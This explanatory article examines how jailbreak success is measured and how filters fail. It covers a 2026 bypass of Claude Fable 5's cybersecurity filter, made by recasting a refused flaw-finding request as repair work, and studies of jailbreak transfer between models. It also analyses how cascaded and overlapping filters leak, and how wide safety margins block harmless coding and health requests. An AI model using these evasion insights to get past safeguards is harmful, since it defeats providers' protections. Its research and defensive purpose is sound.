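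Baselines as high as model B's occur in published tests. On the merged list of rules that Chu and colleagues built, baseline compliance reached 52% overall and 80% to 94% in categories such as adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found that many did not violate any provider's policy under any reasonable reading, such as a request in the adult category for tips on using dating apps.

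The political activities category had a similar problem. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten questions with the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one question would clearly have violated the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several questions only asked whether the model was able to do something forbidden. Llama 3 refused to answer the one question that was a clear violation.

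The baseline also has to allow as many attempts as the jailbreak. Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but sent each plain question only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain question to Llama 2 50 times, with the model set to choose its words more randomly, and 83% of the questions got at least one answer that the judge accepted. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' study scored 88% on the same model. Its uplift is 57 points over the single-attempt baseline of 31%, but only 5 points over the repeated baseline. The 5-point figure is approximate because the two studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effect could have come from repeated attempts.

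### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over one bypass took Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released it on June 9 together with Claude Mythos 5, which was the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted cyberdefenders. At launch, Anthropic warned that Fable's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Testers in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

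Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's cybersecurity filter. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed their report at Anthropic's request and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and written new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Moussouris mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. Fable complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

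Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with US officials and was reportedly concerned about frontier models in general. On Friday, June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

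In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws "without requiring a bypass". In later tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If Amazon's prompt had "transferred" from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5, the result would therefore have revealed little about GPT-5.5's safeguards.

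Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but about 100 cybersecurity professionals also said that several other companies' models could do similar reviews. They said so in an open letter against the controls, described by Kahn (2026) in Fortune. Some of the flaws in the tests were already public, so weaker models could have learned about them in training. Matching Fable on those flaws does not show that they would match it on undiscovered flaws.

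On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extremely strong. But the new filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more.

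The security benefit was probably small because blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, CyberScoop expected the change to make defensive work with Fable even harder. The article also quotes Christopher Padilla, a former US export-control official, who welcomed the end of the controls but criticized the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

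### How a safety margin works

A filter can rarely determine whether a request is harmful. It estimates how dangerous the request looks, and the provider chooses the level at which to block it. For example, a filter might score requests from 0 to 1, with harmful ones scoring above 0.6. If the provider sets the cutoff at 0.3 to be safe, the filter also blocks all requests in the safety margin between 0.3 and 0.6, most of which are harmless.

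The margin also limits the damage a jailbreak can do. Suppose rewording a request lowers its score by 0.2. With the cutoff at 0.3, requests that originally scored between 0.3 and 0.5 would now get through, all of them from the margin. With the cutoff at 0.6, harmful requests that originally scored up to 0.8 would get through. A wider margin makes it harder for an attacker to get a dangerous request through, but it also blocks more requests from ordinary users.

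Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin for cybersecurity than it had used in any previous launch. The company distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which get requests from the margin past the filter; narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behavior; and universal ones. It classified every Fable jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a more detailed account of what the filter should block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes:

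- **Prohibited uses**, such as making ransomware or sabotaging a power system, offer attackers far more than defenders. The filter should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it, are part of normal security work but also of real attacks. Fable 5's filter should block these too, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users.
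- **Low-risk dual uses** include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. The filter allows many of these requests and blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign uses** include debugging and repairing simple or already identified flaws. The filter should leave them alone, but sometimes blocks them by mistake.

Amazon's test involved two of these classes. Asking a model to find flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use, and asking it to repair known flaws is benign. The rewording made a borderline request look more like one the filter should allow.

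A provider with a wide safety margin refuses many harmless requests, and any prompt that gets around one of those refusals can be reported as a jailbreak. A provider with no margin answers the same requests directly, so there is no jailbreak to report. A simple count of jailbreaks can therefore make the more cautious provider look less safe.

The size of a margin can also change during a study. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about ordinary health. It then rewrote the rules used to train the filter, took advice from experts and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the update announced on August 7 reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. A tester who measured baseline compliance in July and jailbreak success in late August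 would have credited the jailbreak with answers that the new filter allowed anyway.

### How serious the Fable bypass was

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the export controls in a post on X on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks disputed that the bypass was minor. Fable's guardrails kept the public from using the unrestricted abilities of Mythos, and he considered a way past them to a cyberweapon serious. He added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

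This argument does not depend on what Amazon's researchers extracted, because a demonstration shows only some of what a technique can do. With a model as capable as Mythos behind the filter, other outputs could be much worse. Anthropic had acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A government that waited for a dangerous output before acting might act too late.

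Gaps in a filter are not all equally dangerous, even when the model behind it is powerful. Researchers can test how far a jailbreak technique reaches, and Anthropic found that this one exposed no ability unique to Mythos. As Anthropic pointed out on the day of the order, hardly any strong model could stay on the market if any bypass of its filter were grounds for withdrawal, since no company can yet prevent narrow jailbreaks.

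The bypass may not have been the government's only reason for acting. According to Tom's Hardware, the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the controls are weaker evidence of how serious officials thought the bypass was.

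Anthropic judged the bypass by what an attacker could gain from it compared with existing tools, which is a broader sense of uplift than the one used above. By that measure, an attacker would gain almost nothing for the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic still accepted that its filter had let through a request it should have blocked, and called the behavior a borderline case.

Moussouris denied that a bypass had taken place. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she argued that no provider could remove a model's ability to help with this work without making it worse at defense. In an Atlantic interview that Willison (2026) quotes, she called what happened "the model working as intended" and said that Anthropic was not paying her. She had also signed the open letter against the controls.

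Her disagreement with Anthropic is about whether Amazon's researchers made one request or two. If they wanted a list of flaws all along, they used the repair task to disguise a request that Fable had already refused, and the result was a jailbreak. If repairing code is a separate task, they made a forbidden request and then an allowed one, and the model handled both correctly. The text of the request doesn't show which interpretation is right, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn points out that an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses.

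Moussouris wrote that the behavior could not meaningfully be fixed and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic later blocked the specific technique almost completely, but this caused more false positives in routine coding and debugging, much as she had predicted.

### How the rule itself moved

For some requests, what Anthropic forbids depends on what other companies' models can do. In the classes described above, finding a flaw is a high-risk use if other widely available models cannot easily find it, and a low-risk use otherwise. If a competitor releases a better model, the same output from Fable can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk, even though Fable has not changed.

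Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to discover the flaw when no other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak result today would add nothing, because every security scanner now detects the flaw. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks accounts for what is already available.

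If every company permits whatever is available elsewhere, the least cautious one effectively sets the rule for all of them. This would be hard to reverse where a model's weights are public, since nobody can recall them. Anthropic limits the risk by considering what other companies' models allow mainly for requests to find flaws. It still bans making ransomware, even if another company's model will write it.

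Within months, Anthropic changed its rule in the direction Moussouris had wanted. Claude Opus 5, released in July, had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Anthropic allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic still blocked searching compiled programs for them, a technique attackers use more often. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the same permission for Fable, though exploit development remained forbidden. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter.

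Anthropic kept a wide margin around the new rule, citing Fable 5.1's greater cyber capabilities, and said that the filter was still more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5. The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says that its safeguards are as strong as before. If Amazon's researchers repeated their test today, Fable would be allowed to carry out the security review that it refused in June, and a successful rewording would no longer be evidence that anyone had broken a rule.

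## Why different models can fail on the same prompt

If every provider adopted the same usage policy and switched off its filters, some jailbreaks would still work on one model and fail on another. Researchers can approximate this by running open-weight models on their own machines. Two studies from 2026 did so, and their results seem to disagree. One found that jailbreaks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. The other found that even when models share the same training data and refusal training, noticeably different prompts get them to answer instead of refusing.

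### How similar models share jailbreaks

Before a language model chooses its words, it converts the prompt into long lists of numbers called representations. These are hard to compare directly between models, because each model uses its own coordinates and the lists can differ in length. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, therefore compared which prompts each model places close together. Their measure takes three steps:

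1. Run about 10,000 harmless prompts through both models and record the representation at the end of each prompt, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
2. For every prompt, list the 100 other prompts whose representations are closest to it in each model.
3. Count how many of these neighbors appear on both models' lists, and average the count over all prompts.

The similarity score is this average divided by 100. Two models that share 40 neighbors per prompt score 0.40. Unrelated lists would share only about one neighbor, since 100 is 1% of 10,000. The researchers rarely saw a score above 0.5.

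To measure transfer, the researchers applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and scored them with the judge from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers. To score transfer, they took the prompts above a chosen strength on the source model and averaged their success on the target model. To compare pairs of models, they used a version of this score that is the same whichever model is the source.

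Jailbreaks tended to transfer more between models with more similar representations, and no highly similar pair had little transfer. In a February talk, Angell (2026) described the correlation as loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Models from the same family were usually more similar than models from different families. Angell thought this might be because developers train a family's models on the same data or train one model on another's output.

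A jailbreak's strength on the source model also helped predict whether it would transfer. Part of the reason may be statistical. For nearly one prompt in five, a model's ten answers received both the lowest and highest possible scores. A prompt that succeeds only occasionally on the source model may do so by chance, which would not help it succeed on another model.

Jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than those that disguise the request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that ordinary language exploits what models have in common, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Some of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since a model has to decode a cipher before it can answer, and some models can't. In the talk, Angell showed a model that misunderstood a garbled request and gave harmless advice. But even one well-known persona jailbreak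 was highly effective on only three to six of the 20 models.

Other research also points to causes inside the models. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a pattern of internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of other classes, which suggests that jailbreaks that look unrelated may exploit the same mechanism. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026) covers jailbreaks that add a string of nonsense to a request. It identifies three properties that correlate strongly with transfer, one of which concerns the model's internal response to the request without the string. How well a jailbreak transfers can therefore vary with the request.

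### Making one model resemble another

To test whether similarity causes transfer or only correlates with it, Angell and colleagues tried to make three pairs of models more similar and see whether transfer rose. In each pair, they trained the smaller model, the student, on the larger one's answers to harmless instructions. They also included refusals of harmful requests, because without them the student lost its refusal training. The training data contained no jailbreaks.

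Similarity rose quickly and then leveled off. It went from 0.28 to 0.42 when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned from a larger Gemma 2 model, and rose by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreak transfer from the student to the teacher also rose in all three pairs. The increase was modest for the original 10,329 prompts. At least in the pairs with bigger models, it was larger for prompts the researchers had optimized against the student, and Angell put that relative increase at almost 50% or more.

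The teacher did not change, so each of the original prompts was as likely to break it as before. The transfer rate for these prompts could change only because a different set of them counted as strong on the student. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student at first and 20 of them work on the teacher, for a transfer rate of 20%. If the student learns to refuse 40 of the prompts that never worked on the teacher, the rate rises to 20 out of 60, or 33%, even though no additional prompts work on the teacher.

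Something similar happened with the well-known persona jailbreak, which scored almost 0.9 out of 1 on the original Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the jailbreak, and Qwen began to refuse it after training on Llama's answers. Qwen's weaknesses then predicted Llama's better, partly because Qwen had lost some that Llama did not have. The optimized prompts are better evidence that similarity between models helps an attack to transfer, because the researchers created new prompts for the retrained Qwen.

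Even there, the training may have changed more than similarity. The student had written the refusals in its training data, so extra practice at refusing could explain some of its new behavior. When a listener asked whether the student's robustness came from the teacher or from the additional training, Angell said there was not enough evidence to tell. Another listener pointed out that a model would represent harmless text almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet would refuse very different requests. Angell agreed that someone could construct such counterexamples, but argued that finding a correlation using only harmless prompts made the result stronger.

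### Many models from the same training recipe

The second study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), tested how much randomness in training matters, using models that should be as alike as separate models can be. A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of text to produce a base model, then post-trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve randomness. In pretraining, a number called the seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.

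The researchers started with 75 one-billion-parameter base models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for a dataset differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave every base model the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models, all with the same refusal training.

Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model, WildGuard, judged whether each answer was a refusal. Every model thus had a list of 3,212 rates showing how often each prompt got past its refusals. The researchers compared models by correlating these lists. Since 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected for the noise:

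corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability here means how closely a model's list would match a second list from the same model. With a measured correlation of 0.930 and a reliability of 0.945 for each model, the corrected correlation is 0.984.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that reliably break one and also reliably break the other |
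|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Using a different pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. The last column shows transfer rates under a strict threshold, where a prompt is reliable if the model failed to refuse it at least 90% of the time. Even models from the same pretraining run reached only 75.0%, so 75.0% is the fairest baseline for the other two figures.

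The most effective attack also changed. Some of the prompts combined harmful requests with 91 reusable templates, and Chang and colleagues looked for the template that worked best on each model. The best template was the same in 67% of pairs of models with different post-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Many of these changes could be due to small differences between two good templates, but larger differences sometimes reversed too. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from another run with the same data, compared with 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run.

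These differences were consistent enough to identify a model's pretraining run. Using only the lists of rates, the researchers matched all 75 pretraining runs to their second post-trained copies, and 50 random prompts were enough to find the right run 98% of the time. Identifying the dataset was much harder. Using all the prompts, they matched 24 of 50 models to the right dataset.

Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with the same seed, the same data in the same order and the same starting weights, but the repeats did not reproduce the original run's weaknesses. Tiny differences in how graphics processors calculate are enough to make such runs diverge from the first training step. After post-training, models from the original run and the two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, much closer to the 0.814 for separate runs on that dataset than to the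 0.985 for models that shared a run. A company that retrained a model from scratch might therefore find that some old jailbreaks no longer worked and some new ones did, even if it had changed nothing on purpose.

The effect persisted with different refusal examples. When the researchers replaced the safety data for three base models with other public safety data, the difference between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before. But both models in each pair still had the same safety data, so the test does not measure how much further apart two models would be if their developers had chosen different refusal examples, as competing companies do.

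Ordinary requests showed a similar pattern. On the dataset the researchers studied most closely, models from separate runs had a correlation of 0.890 for harmful requests without a jailbreak and 0.851 for harmless ones. Models from the same run reached about 0.99 for both. Two models trained under the same rules can therefore differ in which plain requests they answer, and so in their baseline compliance on a given topic.

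### Which prompts break a model and how often it breaks

A model's overall attack success rate is a separate matter from the list of prompts that break it. For example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 prompts work on a source model, and someone tries all 1,000 on two other models:

- Model X breaks on 20 prompts, all of which also work on the source.
- Model Y breaks on 100 prompts, of which 20 also work on the source.

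The transfer rate from the source is 20% for both models. Model X has only some of the source's weaknesses and no others, while Model Y is as easy to break as the source but has mostly different weaknesses. To tell these cases apart, a tester also needs the success rate of the whole prompt pool against each model, which is 2% for X and 10% for Y.

In Chang and colleagues' study, pretraining data strongly affected how often the models broke but had little effect on which prompts broke them. Differences between pretraining datasets accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' average failure rates, differences between base models trained on the same dataset for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. These shares are imprecise, and the one for datasets could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

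One model per dataset is too few to compare even average rates reliably. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, they misidentified the safer dataset in 23.4% of comparisons, judged against the average of all six models per dataset. A single model's rate was typically about 3.4 percentage points from its dataset's average, and the datasets differed by about as much. Comparisons between companies also usually rely on one version of each model. A gap of a few points between two providers may therefore reflect chance variation in training, though nobody has measured how large that variation is in the biggest models.

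### Whether the two findings conflict

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A correlation of 0.811 is high, and jailbreaks that worked well on one of Chang and colleagues' models usually worked on others. For each model, the researchers took the 10% of prompts that broke it most often. These prompts broke a model trained on the same data in another run only about 7% less often, and a model trained on different data about 8% less often. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that strong jailbreaks transfer better.

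Some of this agreement arises because certain templates work well against almost any model and certain requests are easy to refuse. Chang and colleagues estimated both effects for each model and subtracted them, leaving a measure of how well a particular template worked with a particular request. On this measure, the gap between models from the same run and models from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. These two effects therefore explain much of why jailbreaks transfer, but the success of a specific combination depends much more on the individual model.

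The studies are harder to reconcile on the role of shared data. Angell offered it as one reason why models in the same family are similar, but it made little difference to which prompts broke Chang and colleagues' models. One possible explanation is that models in a commercial family often share more than data. If one model is trained on another's answers, it may also acquire some chance features of the other's training. Another is that pairs of models with "different" data were trained on much of the same text, since the 25 datasets came from only five groups of related sources.

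Sharing a base model is a stronger connection. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models adapted from the same pretrained model. The researchers used the original model's representations to predict which jailbreaks would work on an adapted version not used to build the predictor. For models derived from Llama 2 7B Chat, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more. Providers that build on the same published weights may therefore share many weaknesses, even if their rules and additional training differ.

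Chang and colleagues did not calculate the neighbor measure, so it is less clear whether it would detect the differences between pretraining runs. They did compare how the models represent refusal, and in each model they found a direction in the representations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing this direction made the model stop refusing most harmful requests. Removing the direction found in a different pretraining run had almost no effect until they rotated it to match the model's coordinates. It then worked nearly as well as the model's own direction in most cases. They caution that this does not prove the two directions are the same.

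Rotating a model's representations does not change which prompts are neighbors. Two pretraining runs could therefore score as very similar on Angell and colleagues' measure and still be jailbroken by different prompts. If so, the measure would help estimate how much two models' weaknesses overlap in general, but not predict whether a specific prompt will transfer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks that directly altered a language model's internal representations, instead of the prompt's text, broke the models they were designed for but failed on others. The rotation result may also help explain this. Text prompts have an advantage in transferring between models because every model can process the same words, whereas a change to one model's internal numbers may mean nothing in another's coordinates.

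### From small open models to commercial services

All of these experiments used models much weaker than today's leading ones. Chang and colleagues chose models with one billion parameters because they needed several complete pretraining runs on the same data, which become very expensive at larger sizes. On the one dataset where they tested three sizes, the gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only the data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Three sizes are too few to show a trend. The tighter correlation among Angell's larger models might suggest that large models represent text more similarly, in which case chance differences between training runs could matter less for them.

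The first study used larger models, but all came from three open-weight families, and most are now more than two years old. The training experiment covered only three pairs, each with one pass through the data and one group of settings. The experiment is good evidence that the effect can occur, but not a reliable estimate of its size for a new commercial model.

Chang and colleagues' judge also checked only for refusals, and it missed many of them. It put the jailbreaks' average success rate at 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after the researchers corrected for its errors. To check whether these errors had created the main result, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. In the hand labels, models from the same run still agreed more than models from separate runs. The difference was 0.156 on the uncorrected scale, compared with 0.203 when the judge scored the same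 answers. The pattern also held when the researchers used WildGuard's labels for whether an answer was harmful instead of its labels for refusal. None of these checks shows that the answers would have been useful to an attacker, and a model with one billion parameters contains little dangerous knowledge.

Neither study included a provider's filters or account checks. The results are therefore less useful for predicting what will happen on a commercial service, but differences in moderation cannot explain the failed transfers. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, 39% of the prompts that reliably broke one model did not reliably break another with the same data and refusal training. So a failed transfer between two companies' models is not by itself evidence that the second company's rules stopped the jailbreak.

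To attribute failed transfer to differences in moderation rules, a tester would have to show that jailbreak prompts fail to transfer more often between two companies' models than between separately trained models under the same rules. Outsiders can't measure the second rate for a closed model, because the provider doesn't offer a separately pretrained version for comparison.

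## How filters around a model stop a transferred prompt

On a commercial service, a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusal training can still fail because a filter blocks the prompt or the answer. A provider can apply its written rules directly by training a filter from a list of what to block and retraining it when the list changes.

### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic has published the details of how it does this. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which takes its name from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to block and which to allow. In their example for chemical weapons, the harmless categories include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The harmful ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Turning such rules into a filter takes four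 steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known kinds of jailbreak.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of jailbreaking techniques, some of them spread over long conversations.
4. The researchers train other language models to tell harmful examples from harmless ones, and add a pool of ordinary text so that the filters learn to leave it alone.

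After every token (a word or piece of a word), the filter for answers estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The service cuts the answer off once this score passes a threshold, so a user may see the start of a blocked answer.

A provider can change what the filter blocks without retraining the main model, as Anthropic did when it updated Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters. Two companies using the same method could still block different requests if they started from different rules.

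These filters also cover only the domains that Anthropic trained them for. The published research concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic later built similar filters for cybersecurity. To build the cybersecurity filters, it started with a collection of exchanges that broke its rules, then added automated attacks and gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents. These filters are unlikely to stop a prompt that gets a model to write erotic fiction, although Anthropic's policy forbids such fiction.

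### The cost in refusals and computing

The first version of the method produced two main results, each from a different filter. To test one filter against human attackers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unfiltered model gives. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but a fault in the test system had let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged the answer.

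The filters in that test blocked too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use. The researchers then trained more practical filters, which cut the jailbreak success rate in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%. The new filters increased refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic has since acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

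The latest published version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares four designs. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if the answers it gets to more than five of eight test questions are at least half as detailed as an unfiltered model's.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts by testers | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
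| One filter for prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last design is a simple calculation on the main model's internal representations. The model produces these anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computing. During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger filter, and the system then combined the two scores with nearly equal weight. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

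Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first version. The probe accounts for less than half of that drop, because the researchers' rebuilt version of the oldest design already refused only 0.073% of requests. The new design mainly reduced the amount of computing needed.

The improvement in security is also less certain than the table suggests. At the rate testers found high-risk jailbreaks in the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four on average. If the discoveries were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers changed the test questions and the rewards between some of the contests. Expert testers outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small and a larger filter, though they needed automated tools and much effort.

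A provider that chooses a wide safety margin refuses many more requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the model's filters at launch as "quite sensitive".

### Why a working prompt is untested against another filter

An attacker who develops a jailbreak on one model keeps only the versions that the model answers. This selects for prompts that defeat the model's refusal training, but not for prompts that look harmless to another company's filter, which the attacker has never encountered.

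Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 versions of a prompt on an unfiltered model and 20 of them work. If a second provider's filter misses 10% of such prompts, about two of the 20 will get past it, and that provider's model may still refuse those two. If the attacker had developed the prompt on the second provider's service instead, every version they kept would have passed the filter at least once.

This example assumes that disguising a prompt to defeat refusal training does not affect how easily the filter detects it. The disguise could make detection easier, because Anthropic trains its filters on known kinds of jailbreak and on attempts to set up coded communication. It could also make detection harder, because a disguise that hides a request's purpose from a model may hide it from a filter too.

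Providers build these filters differently. Anthropic's probe reads the representations inside Claude, which an outsider cannot copy and practice on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade at Google that also begins with a probe. Cases go on to the second stage, a language model that works from written instructions, only if the probe's score falls between two thresholds.

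Filters can still share weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared how different filters ranked the same jailbreak attempts and found that two separate filter models agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with a filter model, even though all of them had learned from similar data. Combining the probe with a filter model also stopped more attacks than combining the two filter models. All of these filters came from Anthropic, so the comparison does not show how much the mistakes of different companies' filters overlap.

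### The arithmetic of layers

This overlap largely determines how much protection a second filter adds. Suppose a model would comply with 60% of a set of jailbreak prompts if it had no filters, and the provider adds two filters that each miss 10% of the prompts. If the misses are independent, the share of prompts that succeed is

0.60 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Now suppose that a prompt that fools one filter also fools the other 80% of the time:

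0.60 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.048, or 4.8%

Each filter still misses 10% of all the prompts, but attackers succeed eight times as often. A provider that tested the filters one at a time would get the same results in both cases. With a single filter, 6% of prompts would succeed, so adding the overlapping filter stops only a fifth of those.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, points out that the strong filter in a cascade checks only the traffic flagged by a first filter that uses less compute. If each filter misses 10% of the attacks that reach it, the first lets 10% through and the strong one misses a tenth of the other 90%, so together they miss 19%.

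| Filters around the model | Jailbreak prompts missed by the filters | Prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| One filter | 10% | 6% |
| Two filters on all traffic, independent misses | 1% | 0.6% |
| Two filters on all traffic, 80% overlap | 8% | 4.8% |
| Cheap filter, then a strong one on flagged traffic | 19% | 11.4% |

With these numbers, the cascade protects less than a single filter running on all traffic. Providers limit that loss by making the small filter very easy to trigger. In Anthropic's cascade of two filter models, the small one flagged about 10% of all traffic. Refusing that much would be unacceptable, but a flag only sent the traffic to the larger filter.

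The table also assumes that the model complies as readily with the prompts that pass the filters as with the rest. A heavy disguise may get a request past a filter but make it harder for the model to answer correctly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested two attacks that each split a request into harmless-looking pieces and disguise the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other reduced it to 49%. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

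### One prompt on 23 models

In September 2025, a researcher working on tools to monitor AI agents found a jailbreak almost by accident. The researcher took two or three hours to make the prompt reliable on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models tried. In 2026 the researcher published results for 23 models from seven providers but kept the prompt private.

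The test used the 179 requests in ClearHarm, which covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and cyberattacks. The researcher sent each request alone and inside the jailbreak, with the model's reasoning off or minimal and, where possible, also with it set to high. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers by the specificity-and-convincingness method described earlier, and only a perfect score counted as a success. This standard excludes some harmful answers, such as a partly complete one that Grok 4.5 gave to a cyber request.

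Of the 21 models tested, 17 gave at least one fully successful answer with little or no reasoning, and 15 did with high reasoning. The prompt worked almost every time on all the DeepSeek models. Its average success rate was 47% on cyberattacks and 37% on other topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests without reasoning and 19 with it.

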